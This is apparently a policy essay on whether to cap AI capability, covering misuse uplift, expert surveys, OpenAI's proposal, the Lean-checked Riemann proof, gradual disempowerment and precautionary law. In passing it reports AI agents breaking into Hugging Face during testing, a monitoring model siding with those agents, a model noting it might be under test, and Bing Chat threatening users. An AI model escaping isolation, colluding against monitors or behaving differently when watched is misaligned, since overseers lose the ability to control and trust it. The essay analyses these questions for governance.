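Misuse justifies a cap only if someone with bad intentions could get past a more capable model's safeguards and use its help to carry out an attack that would otherwise have failed or done less damage. Researchers call this extra help uplift. Measuring it requires comparing what the same person could do with and without the model.

AI's ability to carry out cyberattacks is well established. OpenAI rates Astra "Critical" for hacking ability, the highest level in its safety framework. This means that with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI assigned this rating itself, but the Hugging Face attack independently shows that AI agents can break into a real company.

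How much these capabilities will help criminals is less certain. OpenAI restricts Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to selected users and reports that its safeguards are harder to bypass than GPT-5.6 Sol's were. Defenders can also use such models to find and repair flaws first. Axios reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other companies have warned that time is running out to prepare for AI-enabled attacks on critical infrastructure. That warning is a reason to strengthen hospitals and power grids now, but it doesn't show how many attacks have occurred.

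Narayanan and Kapoor would put most of the defences outside the model. They argue that a model writing a persuasive email usually can't detect whether the user wants to sell shoes or steal a password, while an email filter can check the message for signs of fraud when it arrives. This approach works best where defenders have a second chance to stop an attack. It works less well against a new virus, which could spread before anyone identified it.

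The best public test of biological uplift from AI found little effect. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience eight weeks to learn tasks that resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and leading AI models with safety filters off, and 76 to use the internet alone. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

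Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the core sequence of growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. More AI users succeeded at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), though chance could plausibly explain the gap. The models often gave them incorrect sequences and materials for assembling DNA. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

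These figures don't rule out an effect from AI. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but the work turned out to be much harder. They calculate that, with so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. AI users were ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. When the researchers pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI might therefore have slightly hindered people or more than doubled their chances.

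The trial could understate today's danger because it used models from mid-2025 and tested novices with only four hours of training in using AI. A trained biologist would be better able to spot a model's mistakes. The trial could also overstate the danger because the researchers supplied a working laboratory and materials that an attacker would have to obtain. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

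Even so, the trial gives reason not to treat a model's exam results as a measure of biological danger. Leading models had outscored experts on written tests of biological knowledge, yet novices who used such models still mostly failed in the laboratory. The case for a cap on these grounds would be far stronger if a larger trial with current models found a clear increase in the work novices completed. If it again found little increase, this particular argument for a cap would weaken, however well the models scored on written tests.

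### Change too fast for safeguards

The worry about speed is that AI will take over more of the work of AI research, so that new abilities arrive faster than people can test models, repair software and pass laws. A dangerous ability would then appear before the protection against it, and people could misuse it or lose control of the AI. Because speed does no harm by itself, anyone who cites it as a harm has to name the danger and the protection that would come too late.

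There is good evidence that safeguards are already under time pressure. Before the main Hugging Face attack, agents had exploited the same kind of internal software and overloaded it. Wijk and colleagues report that this caused an outage on 4 July and that OpenAI opened a security investigation the next day. OpenAI switched to a fresh copy of the software on 6 July and approved a restart on 7 July. By the afternoon of 8 July, agents were passing messages through the new copy. Outside testers also have little time. Apollo had three days with Astra and cited the short window as another reason not to draw firm conclusions from its results.

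But this pressure came at least partly from decisions that companies can change. OpenAI could have kept its experiments paused for a month while it looked for other weaknesses, and it could give testers weeks instead of days. The episode supports requiring developers to finish a security review before restarting, but it does not show that AI was improving too fast for any review to work.

It is more doubtful that AI is already accelerating its own development. In September 2026 Anthropic reported no sustained doubling in the pace of its own research. This is one company's assessment of itself, but it is somewhat more credible because it does not help Anthropic's campaign for a speed limit. The result is evidence against the claim that a runaway acceleration has begun, though there could be a smaller increase now or a large one later. The case for a speed limit therefore rests on a forecast,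 and its supporters should present it as one.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect society to have more time than such forecasts suggest. They distinguish inventing new AI methods from the slower work of building products and getting people to use them. Factory owners took decades to benefit fully from electricity because they had to reorganise their buildings and work to suit it. Hospitals, courts and banks may be just as slow to adopt AI, which would give regulators time to catch mistakes. The argument is strong for harms such as medical errors or lost jobs, but slow adoption offers little protection against harm that begins inside an AI company, which uses its newest models before anyone else does.

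### What surveys of experts measure

Campaigners often support these arguments with a number. Aaron Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which expects catastrophe if anyone builds superintelligence with current methods. He told TVW, a public affairs broadcaster in Washington State, that the median view in an AI Impacts survey of AI researchers was something like a 10% chance that the technology "kills us all if we keep building it".

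If the median answer is 10%, half of the researchers answered 10% or lower and half answered 10% or higher. They could nearly all agree, or one large group could have answered 1% and another 50%. A survey like this measures what the people who replied believed when they answered a particular question. Their answers can depend heavily on the wording, because a question might ask only about everyone dying or also count a permanent loss of human power.

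The 10% is a judgement by researchers, not a measured frequency. An insurer can estimate how many young drivers will crash this year by counting crashes among thousands of similar drivers, but nobody has a record of other civilisations that built advanced AI and died. Researchers also can't improve their estimates by checking past ones against what happened, as weather forecasters do every day. They know how AI systems work, but the outcome also depends on how governments, companies and armies behave, and they may have no special knowledge of that.

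The survey is useful against the claim that only cranks worry about extinction, but much less useful in a calculation. Someone might multiply the median answer, 10%, by eight billion people and conclude that 800 million expected deaths justify any limit. That figure rests on opinion, and it leaves out how much the proposed limit would reduce the risk, which respondents were not asked to estimate.

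Researchers who disagree about AI risk can have different dangers in mind as well as different probabilities. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks people exaggerate the risk of an AI takeover. TVW quotes him as calling "capture and centralized control of AI" the biggest danger, because AI will come to control what information people see. His fear and Scher's call for different rules, and averaging their answers would hide that difference.

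### Harms that no evidence could count against

The most common mistake is to describe a harm so broadly that no observation could count for or against it. For example, a campaigner might say that advanced AI will escape human control. She calls it proof when agents attack Hugging Face, but when a later model behaves well in tests, she says it is only pretending. She would reach the same conclusion whatever the model did, so she has stopped using evidence.

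Her suspicion has some basis. Astra often mentioned in its reasoning that it might be in a test, so its good behaviour there is weaker evidence. But she could say what would reassure her. For example, testers could plant examples of sabotage and measure how many the monitors catch. If the monitors kept catching nearly all of them as models grew more capable, she would have a reason to worry less.

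Opponents of limits can make the same mistake. If they dismiss both the Hugging Face attack and AISI's incident as badly configured tests, they should say what kind of incident would change their minds. An attack by a released model with all its safeguards on would be a reasonable answer.

Supporters of a limit should be able to name a specific harm, trace the steps from higher capability to that harm, and say what evidence would make them doubt each step. One claim that meets this standard is that agents more capable than today's will break into other companies' systems during testing even when their developer has isolated them properly. A developer can test this claim by isolating its agents, having outside experts look for a way out, and publishing the experts' findings.

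## Decide whether AI should stay within what people can follow

Better isolation might stop AI agents from breaking into other companies, but it would not help people who no longer understand what the agents are doing. OpenAI treats that lack of understanding as a danger in itself. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman propose limits that depend on how far AI has moved ahead of people.

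### OpenAI's proposal

Altman and Brockman propose two principles. The first is "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", which could rise as confidence in safety techniques increases and as human abilities grow. The second is that a developer must demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. At the first threshold, they want the test to focus on monitorability.

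The two principles can give different answers. Suppose a developer convinces everyone that its safeguards work on a system far more capable than any human. The second principle would allow the system, but the first might not, since Altman and Brockman think even a perfectly aligned system could be beyond human control. They would also relax the first limit as confidence in safeguards grows, however, so the first principle adds something to the second only if some gap between people and AI is too wide no matter how good the safeguards are. Altman seems to believe such a gap exists. In the post that NDTV Profit reproduces, he expects monitorability and alignment to hold back progress at first, and the question of how much smarter AI should be to follow soon.

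Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that the proposal leaves open where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obey it, and what would happen to one that didn't. A company could therefore endorse the proposal today without agreeing to stop anything. OpenAI's leaders were more specific about enforcement in 2023, when they wanted an international inspectorate and suggested that tracking computing power and energy use could make it workable. The new proposal includes no inspector, though it does offer a possible measure, log-perplexity (a model's average error in predicting text).

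It is also unclear which people AI should be compared with. The standard could be an average adult, the best specialist in each field, or a team of specialists with the best available software. If software counts, better AI tools would raise the limit on AI.

### Four things "follow" could mean

A rule that keeps AI within what people can follow could protect any of four abilities. People might need to understand a system's reasons, or only to check its results. They might need to keep up with the system so that they can step in before it acts again. Or they might need to keep making the important decisions, whatever the system does in between.

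A system can leave people some of these abilities and take away others. If judges have to set bail by a six-line formula, anyone can understand the formula and check the arithmetic, but the judges no longer decide. Doctors at a hospital that uses a scan reader nobody understands might still choose the treatment.

### The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude, the company's AI model. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns the pattern of the prime numbers, and many mathematicians considered it the most famous open problem in their field. Alpöge released a four-page note rather than an ordinary paper, along with about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a formal language for writing proofs that software can verify.

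Nobody yet understands the whole proof. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Alpöge put its length at about 60,000 pages. He guessed that most of it was unnecessary. In his note, he conceded that he was presenting a complete argument "before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics" (quoted in *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Mint, 2026).

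People could check the proof, however, and did so within a day. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a small part of Lean, the kernel, checks the argument for gaps using basic logical axioms. A kernel can have bugs, but programmers have written versions in several languages, and the same bug is unlikely to appear in all of them. On 21 November the communities that maintain Lean and Mathlib, its library of mathematics, certified the proof. Andrew Sutherland of MIT confirmed that all 175,187 files passed and that the main theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026).

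The kernel could not confirm that the code stated the problem correctly, and a flawless proof of the wrong statement would be useless. International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* noted before the certification that experts had to check this too. They used two independent tools to compare Alpöge's theorem with the definition already in Mathlib, and the two matched.

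Whether people kept up with Claude depends on whether they were trying to check the proof or understand it. Alpöge dated his discovery to 15 November, and the certification came six days later. But mathematicians are expected to spend months understanding how the proof works, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. They would fall further behind if such results came every week. Something similar has already happened at OpenAI, where Jakub Pachocki describes a model answering long-standing mathematical questions one after another in a single Slack thread, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*.

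People also kept control of the important decisions. Alpöge steered Claude towards a promising approach, then asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for permission to announce the result. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November. It will consider paying only after at least two years have passed since the proof's publication and mathematicians generally accept it.

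A law against AI whose reasons people can't understand would therefore have covered this proof, at least for now. A law against AI whose results people can't check would not have covered it, and neither would a rule about decisions. A rule about speed might or might not have. The first law might only have delayed publication. According to thezvi in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has already posted a draft that explains the methods, and Alpöge expects others to simplify the argument "massively".

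The case also shows how little a successful check can cover. The verifiers worked on an inert copy of the proof in case the original files contained malicious code, which can be present even when the proof is correct. Lean also doesn't check how an AI system behaved while finding the proof. It would accept a correct proof even from an AI like the one the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which is asked to prove the Riemann Hypothesis and turns the solar system into computing hardware to do it.

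### Why checking results may not be enough

Nothing like Lean exists for most important work. If an AI system proposes a tax reform or a new security design for a company, no program can certify that the proposal is good, so people have to judge the reasons for it. The decline in monitorability that OpenAI found in Astra makes that harder.

Human understanding matters most when AI does AI research. A model that writes part of its successor could introduce a flaw that later models inherit, and people might be relying on several generations of flawed systems before anyone noticed. Amodei says Anthropic doesn't think Claude could safely create one frontier model after another on its own, "without meaningful human supervision or understanding". This limit depends on what people can follow, but it applies only to that one use, so Claude could still write proofs that nobody can read.

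People can lose control of decisions even when an AI system is obedient. Suppose a minister asks a system for the best way to prevent a banking crisis, and it recommends a plan that she can't follow. She can accept or reject the plan, but she can't improve it or notice that it rests on a mistaken idea of what she wanted. If every plan she rejects turns out to have been right, she will soon stop rejecting them. The system then makes the decisions in practice, although she still has the authority to make them. This is the best reading of OpenAI's warning about perfectly aligned AI, although Altman and Brockman assert the danger without explaining how it would arise.

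### Gradual disempowerment

People could also lose influence more slowly, even if they understood every system they used. In 2025 the AI researcher Jan Kulveit and several colleagues named this gradual disempowerment. Governments need citizens to pay taxes and serve in armies, and companies need workers and customers, so people can bargain, strike or refuse to cooperate. If AI does the work and the fighting, governments and companies need people less and have less reason to listen to them. This can happen without any system disobeying anyone. Each replacement can make sense to the manager who orders it, and by the time people object to the overall result, they may have lost the bargaining power to reverse it.

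Competition would push organisations in this direction. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon says that, whatever their original goals, organisations "converge to bringing it about faster and giving more of oneself to it". His comment appears in *Being Against Handoverism*, the blogger thezvi's discussion of the idea of letting AI take charge. Business Today reports that Altman, who opposes a gradual handover, says preventing one means taking account of competitive pressure and of accidental as well as intentional transfers of control.

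Amodei distinguishes AI governing people, which he calls "a terrible idea", from AI doing particular jobs such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Gradual disempowerment makes that distinction harder to maintain. If a city lets AI draft its budget, rank its applicants for housing and schedule its police, its elected council may have little left to decide, even though the city did not hand over government in any single step.

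This is still a forecast, and people have kept political power through earlier waves of automation. Machinery replaced most farm labour in rich countries, but people found other work that employers and governments needed. The forecast depends on AI being able to do the new work too.

Even if this argument is right, it only weakly supports a limit on superintelligence. An employer replaces a clerk once AI does the clerk's work well enough for less money, which doesn't require superhuman ability. A cap above ordinary human skill would still allow this. People who fear this loss have more reason to ask for rules that keep people in particular posts, or that give them income and votes that don't depend on their work.

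Thezvi thinks milder remedies would fail and that not building superintelligence is the only way to avoid a handover without doing something at least as bad. He has found no better plan among those the AI companies offer. This is a fair criticism of the companies, but it does not prove that no better plan exists.

### Aguirre's case against combining three properties

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, proposes a limit based on three properties of an AI system rather than a single scale of intelligence. Autonomy is the ability to act without a person directing each step, generality is the range of tasks the system can do, and intelligence is how well it does them. Aguirre would let developers build powerful systems that lack at least one of these. For instance, he would allow a program that predicts the shapes of proteins far better than any chemist,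 if it does nothing else. He wants governments to block systems that combine all three to a high degree.

His reason is that people can't predict what a general system will be able to do. OpenAI trained GPT-4 to produce text, and it acquired many abilities that its trainers had not planned. Pachocki similarly admits in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* that it was "not at all clear a priori" that particular abilities would appear when they did. If an unpredictable system also acts alone and outperforms its supervisors, they have little chance to correct it when it does something unexpected.

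To enforce the limit, Aguirre proposes capping computation at 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP for training a model and 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP per second for running it. At that speed, a system would need about 116 days to perform as many operations as the largest permitted training run. The second cap matters because a model of fixed ability can still work too fast for its supervisors to follow if its owner gives it enough hardware.

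This proposal is more precise than OpenAI's and would allow many useful tools. But a programmer can easily add autonomy to a general chatbot by writing software that lets it use a computer and keep working until it finishes a task. A system that a regulator approved with two of the properties could therefore gain the third in an afternoon. The caps on computation help because they apply whether or not anyone admits to building an autonomous system, but they would also block very large systems that would never have acted alone.

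### Objections and replies

AI already exceeds people in many fields, and people have not lost control as a result. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) describes how AI went within a year from never beating the weakest professional Go players to never losing to the best. Go programs aren't dangerous, so being better than people can't be dangerous in itself.

Aguirre answers that a Go program only plays Go. Bensinger and colleagues use the same history as a warning. In board games and protein prediction, AI spent little or no time at the level of top professionals before far surpassing them. If general AI improves in the same way, a regulator who waits until it matches people could have very little time to write a limit. Those fields are unusual, though, since a Go program can play millions of games against itself and always learn who won.

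Brock (2026), in *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, doubts that comparing AI's intelligence with people's means anything. He cites the psychologist Edwin Boring, who wrote in 1923 that "intelligence is what the tests test", and notes that Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter later collected about 70 expert definitions. If intelligence doesn't come in amounts, the question of how much smarter than people AI should be has no answer. The argument seriously weakens OpenAI's first principle. It weakens a rule about a human task much less, because testers can count how many planted acts of sabotage a group of reviewers catches without defining intelligence.

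A more practical objection is that checking can be much easier than doing. Anyone can check a finished sudoku faster than they could solve it, and Lean users took a day to certify a proof that mathematicians had sought for more than 160 years. Doctors rely on trials to show that a drug works when nobody knows exactly why. Limiting AI to what people can understand would give up these benefits without improving safety.

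This objection holds for work with a clear test of success, as long as people also control what the system does along the way, but it is weaker for AI research. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime campaigner against building superintelligence, argues that the methods behind the Riemann proof should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including making better AI. Understanding AI replies that such skill may not extend far beyond mathematics and code. Even if Yudkowsky is right, a test can show that a new model scores well without showing whether it will behave well with more freedom, which is what the researchers were worried about.

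People may also be able to use weaker AI to supervise stronger AI. A trusted model would read everything the stronger model does and pass the suspicious parts to a person, who could then oversee far more work than she could read. The computer scientist Boaz Barak favours a similar approach, in which AI monitors help people stay in charge and aligned systems keep ahead of misaligned ones. If it works, the limit could be set well above what people can follow alone. But Barak thinks the world will lose control on its present path, and thezvi notes that his plan would require a cap on the rate of progress that he does not know how to set.

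Pachocki expects AI to help with monitoring too, but probably not fast enough to keep up if training accelerates. Such help can also fail. In the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, the model that read transcripts for the investigators made errors and took the agents' side. Lean is a more encouraging example. It is far less capable than Claude, but it follows fixed rules and works nothing like a language model, so it is unlikely to make the same mistakes as Claude. A supervisor can be much weaker than the system it watches if people know exactly what it checks and it fails in different ways from that system. Nobody has built a supervisor that reliable for open-ended work.

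The strongest moral objection to the limit is that finding the cures people want may require AI more capable than it allows. OpenAI gives the search for treatments as a reason to keep building smarter AI, and Amodei expects AI that takes on larger tasks to save many lives. Mathematics shows that useful results can depend on a more capable model. Pachocki reports that OpenAI had been giving its models open problems for over a year when an upgrade to one model started the run of major answers, so a cap just below that upgrade would have prevented them.

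Supporters of a limit can reply that a cure may come from a narrow tool, which Aguirre would allow, and that doctors can test a drug whose design they don't understand. These replies count against banning every result people can't understand. They are less reassuring if finding the cure requires a general system that plans its own experiments, and neither side knows whether narrow tools will be enough.

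### How the argument goes wrong

People often change the meaning of "follow" halfway through an argument. Someone might point to the unread Riemann proof as a sign that humans are losing control, although people chose the problem, checked the answer and decided what to do with it. An AI company might make the reverse mistake by citing a successful check of a model's work as evidence that the company understands the model.

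A rule can also require human approval without giving people real control. If an official has to review 500 AI recommendations in an eight-hour shift, she has less than a minute for each, and she will approve nearly all of them. A regulator could test whether she is exercising judgment by slipping in some bad recommendations and counting how many she rejects. Asking the system to explain its recommendations is a weaker test, because the explanation could be simple and persuasive but have little to do with how the system reached them.

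The right meaning of "what people can follow" depends on how the AI is used. For a mathematical proof, a reliable check is enough. For a model that helps design its successor, people need to understand the work and have time to stop it. For a government budget, elected officials need to make the choices, even if a machine would make better ones. A limit based on what people can follow is prudent when its supporters can say which human ability it protects in a particular use, show that more capable AI would take that ability away, and name a test that people could pass to raise the limit.

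## Decide how much proof a limit needs

People who want to limit AI mostly worry about systems that nobody has built yet, so they can't prove their case the way a drug company proves that a medicine works. Their opponents can't prove that those systems will be safe either. Governments have had the same problem with chemicals, medicines and new crops. Many have adopted some version of the precautionary principle, a family of rules that allow or require action against a serious threat before anyone has proven that the threat is real.

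### The weak and strong forms

Governments endorsed the best-known weak form of the precautionary principle at a United Nations conference in Rio de Janeiro in 1992. Under Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against a threat of serious or irreversible environmental damage. About 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists wrote a stronger form at the Wingspread conference in 1998. They went beyond removing an excuse for inaction and called for precautions even if scientists had not fully established cause and effect. They also put the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* treats the two statements as the standard examples.

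Critics say neither the weak nor the strong form of the precautionary principle is useful. The philosopher Daniel Steel calls this the dilemma objection in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*. The weak form seems trivial, because no reasonable person demands complete certainty before taking a precaution. The strong form seems to contradict itself, because precautions carry risks too. Surgeons give patients antibiotics to prevent infection, but overuse of antibiotics breeds resistant bacteria. Under a rule against every plausible serious harm, a surgeon would have to both prescribe the drug and withhold it.

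A cap on AI has the same problem. The strong form would forbid a company from training a far more capable model, because people might lose control of it. It would also forbid the cap, because a cap might drive the work into secret projects with worse safeguards. Nobody has proven either harm, but the strong form doesn't require proof.

The weak Rio form is less trivial than critics claim, because people do use the argument it rules out. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes a letter in which Representative Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress opposed SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. They objected that there was "little scientific evidence" that advanced models would cause mass casualties. Under the Rio form, that objection alone could not defeat the bill. But the Rio form doesn't help in choosing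 between a cap, an audit and a better-isolated test environment.

### Gardiner's conditions for planning around the worst case

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner tries to defend the strong form by restricting it. He starts with maximin, a rule for choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows why nobody should follow this rule everywhere. Suppose one option is worth 7 in one scenario and 6 in another, while a second option is worth 15 in the first scenario and 5 in the other. Under maximin, people would choose the first option because its worst outcome is worth 6, compared with 5 for the second. Yet if the first scenario has a 99% chance of happening, the second option is worth 14.9 on average and the first only 6.99.

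Drawing on the philosopher John Rawls, Gardiner therefore accepts maximin only under four conditions:

- People cannot estimate the likelihoods, or can do so only very insecurely.
- They care relatively little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees.
- The options they reject could have unacceptable outcomes.
- The outcomes they are considering are realistic.

Buying insurance is his everyday example. A homeowner gives up money she will hardly miss to avoid being ruined by a fire.

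A permanent loss of control over AI meets the condition about likelihoods, because the surveys that campaigners quote record opinions that researchers can't check against past cases. Companies and police can count cyberattacks, by contrast, so a regulator can compare the costs of attacks with the costs of a rule in the ordinary way.

The condition about gains is much harder to meet. If the cautious option is to keep AI at today's level forever, someone with an incurable disease may care a great deal about the gains she would give up. She would give up less under a three-year limit, although she may not live that long. Supporters can answer that some outcomes are so bad that no gain could make up for them. That is a reasonable view of human extinction, but not of a costly attack on a bank.

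A cap also has to provide the safety it is meant to provide. If the United States stops at some level and another country doesn't, Americans could face the same worst case as before. Maximin gives them a reason to prefer the cap only if the cap binds everyone who could build the dangerous system, or at least makes the worst case less bad.

The main dispute is whether the danger is realistic. Hopster observes that scholars of precaution seem to agree that a danger must be realistic, even though they agree on little else. The bioethicist David Resnik would ask whether scientific arguments support the threat, such as arguments from precedent, analogy or explanatory power, but he wouldn't require a probability. OpenAI's agents set a precedent in July 2026 when they knowingly broke into another company. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor could accept that precedent and still deny that such agents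 would ever gain power people couldn't take back.

Gardiner's conditions therefore give much stronger support to a temporary international limit on systems that might escape control than to a permanent cap in one country. Steel doubts that the conditions help with harder cases. He reads them as describing a precaution that is sure to prevent a catastrophe with almost no downside, which nearly any sensible rule would recommend. Real policies involve painful trade-offs, and a rule for easy cases does not show how to make them.

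People who want to be cautious can also disagree about which choice is cautious. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson imagines a lake that seems to be dying. Adding iron acetate might save it but would harm the animals that drink the water. He values the lake's death at −12 and the harm to the animals at −5.

| | The iron saves the lake | The lake recovers anyway | The lake dies anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
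| Add iron | −5 | −5 | −17 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 |

Under maximin, people do nothing, because −12 is better than −17. Another rule, minimax regret, compares each result with the best possible result in the same scenario. People who add iron can fall short by at most 5, while people who do nothing can fall short by 7, so under this rule they add iron. Someone who wants an AI cap to avoid a takeover and someone who opposes it for fear of losing a cure could both call themselves cautious, so each should say which rule they are following.

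### Steel's tests of consistency and proportionality

Steel's own proposal is more useful in hard cases. He treats a precautionary rule as specifying how serious the harm must be, how much evidence is needed, and what precaution follows. One rule would ban any activity that could possibly cause irreversible harm. Under another, people should switch to an alternative if they can, but only when there is some scientific evidence of irreversible harm.

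People may set the terms of a precautionary rule differently for each problem, but the rule has to be proportionate. Steel says this requires consistency and efficiency. Consistency means the rule must not also condemn the precaution it recommends. Efficiency means choosing the less costly of the precautions that pass the consistency test. He adds that nobody should use uncertainty as a reason to keep putting off a decision. A review of Steel's *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes consistency and efficiency as guides for building a suitable rule for each context.

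A rule that requires a ban whenever irreversible harm is merely possible fails the consistency test when applied to AI. Advanced AI might lead to irreversible harm, but so might a ban, if it left the technology to a secret military project. Requiring a minimum level of evidence doesn't automatically solve the problem because, as Steel points out, the contradiction returns whenever the evidence for the precaution's own dangers also meets that minimum.

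Supporters can do better by asking for evidence that some steps towards the harm have already happened. The Hugging Face attack meets that standard for loss of control during testing. A requirement to isolate agents and let outside experts try to break out would easily meet it too, because nobody has comparable evidence that isolation causes disasters. A strict cap might also meet it, but its supporters would first have to examine the evidence on secret projects and foreign rivals as carefully as the evidence on AI.

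If isolation and a capability cap would both prevent the harm, isolation is preferable because it is more efficient. A cap is preferable only if isolation would not be enough, for instance because a more capable model could escape any environment its developer can build. Testers can gather some evidence on this by measuring how often successive models escape the same environment.

### What European law asks for

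The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) turned the general idea into guidance for officials. They should start with as complete a scientific evaluation as possible. They may invoke the principle if they have identified a potentially dangerous effect but the data are too weak or conflicting to determine the risk. Any measures they take should meet six requirements. The Commission was writing about health and the environment, but each requirement has a clear counterpart for AI.

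| The Commission's requirement | What it would ask of an AI limit |
|---|---|
| Proportional to the level of protection chosen | Supporters explain why weaker rules would not give enough protection |
| Non-discriminatory | Comparable models face the same rule, whoever built them and wherever |
| Consistent with similar measures | The rule is about as strict as existing rules for comparable dangers |
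| Based on the benefits and costs of acting and of not acting | Supporters count what people would lose by waiting |
| Subject to review | New findings can loosen or tighten the limit |
| Clear about who must produce the evidence | The law names who has to run the missing tests |

The Commission says that measures should not aim at zero risk, which "rarely exists", but it accepts that a total ban is sometimes the only possible response. A prohibition on superintelligence could therefore be proportionate, but only if its supporters had considered the alternatives and found them too weak. The Commission's rule against discrimination is meant to stop governments from using precaution as disguised protectionism. An AI cap that exempted established companies' models while blocking equally capable new ones would deserve suspicion on those grounds.

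The guidance also says that officials should take account of a minority scientific view if the scientists who hold it are credible. This is a low standard for considering a precaution, and it suits AI, where respected researchers disagree about the risk of extinction. The 2025 statement against superintelligence goes further and calls for a prohibition until scientists broadly agree that the technology is safe. A determined minority could then prolong the prohibition regardless of new test results. Under the Commission's guidance, officials would instead re-evaluate a precaution as evidence arrived, and keep it for as long as the data were inconclusive and the risk was too high for society to accept.

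A dispute over animal feed led a court to decide how much evidence a ban needs. The Council of the European Union had withdrawn its permission to use virginiamycin, an antibiotic, as a feed additive because of the risk to human health. Pfizer, the only producer, sued. In 1999 the court's president refused to suspend the ban during the case, ruling that economic interests could not outweigh the need to protect public health, according to the European Court of Justice's *Orders of the President of the Court of First Instance* (1999). Pfizer lost the main case, T-13/99, on 11 September 2002, and the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) records that the court rejected all its claims.

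The judges did not require conclusive evidence that the danger was real, but the case note *Precautionary Principle* quotes them as holding that a preventive measure may not rest on "a purely hypothetical approach to the risk, founded on mere conjecture". Officials must first assess how likely the harm is and how serious it would be. *Case Law*, the law firm Cuatrecasas' summary of later pesticide disputes, adds that authorities may not demand proof of zero risk before they relax a measure, because scientists could never supply it.

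By that standard, "an AI could do something terrible that we cannot imagine" would not justify a limit. The claim that agents can break out of badly isolated tests would clearly be more than conjecture. Biological misuse is a closer case. Its mechanism is known, but the laboratory trial with novices was inconclusive, so the danger remains scientifically uncertain. A judge could accept that uncertainty as a basis for precaution and still find a cap on every frontier model disproportionate.

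### What trade law adds

The World Trade Organization (WTO) agreement on food safety and animal and plant health allows similar precautions. Under Article 5.7, a country may act provisionally when scientific evidence is insufficient, but it must then look for the missing information and review the measure within a reasonable period. According to the Commission's guidance, "provisional" depends on scientific progress rather than a fixed date, and governments should not use tight budgets or political priorities as excuses for excessive delay.

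In 2006 a WTO panel ruled that Europe had unduly delayed approving genetically modified crops. The panel did not decide whether the crops were safe. Europe's mistake was to delay instead of deciding, and an AI pause with no research programme and no date for review would invite the same complaint.

A legal cap on capability makes the duty to find evidence harder to fulfil, because researchers can't study how more capable models behave if no one may build them. They can still test how well monitors catch planted sabotage by existing models, and whether new methods make a model's reasoning readable again. If those tests can't settle the question, a government could license one closely guarded experiment above the cap, so that the cap doesn't block evidence that could justify lifting it.

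### The dispute over evidence-based AI policy

In 2024 and 2025, researchers argued over how much evidence about AI governments should wait for before acting. Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors wrote in 2024 that risks should "meet a high evidentiary standard" before governments adopt policies that require major commitments. Martin Casado, a partner at a16z, wanted governments to keep to existing rules until they understood marginal risk, the danger AI adds beyond what people can already do with other computer systems.

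Casper and colleagues replied that the available evidence is skewed, partly because companies choose what to disclose. In February 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat, an AI assistant for browsing the web, sometimes threatened its users, and Microsoft fixed the problem without publishing a report on the causes. Researchers also find it easier to measure a model's answers in a laboratory than its effects on society. A government that acts only on existing evidence will therefore neglect problems that companies hide or that researchers find hard to measure.

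Casper and colleagues also compare the demand for evidence with the tactics of tobacco and fossil fuel companies, which paid for doubt in order to delay regulation. They print three unlabelled quotations and ask readers to guess who said what. The quotations come from a cancer doctor who testified to Congress about tobacco in 1965, an opponent of climate action in 1990 and the Lofgren letter. They sound alike, but a person opposing a useless rule would also say that it lacked evidence, so the resemblance does not show that the AI risk is real. Casper and colleagues have a stronger point when they complain that five of the 17 authors had undisclosed ties to companies that regulation might affect. Readers needed to know about those ties, although they don't refute the article.

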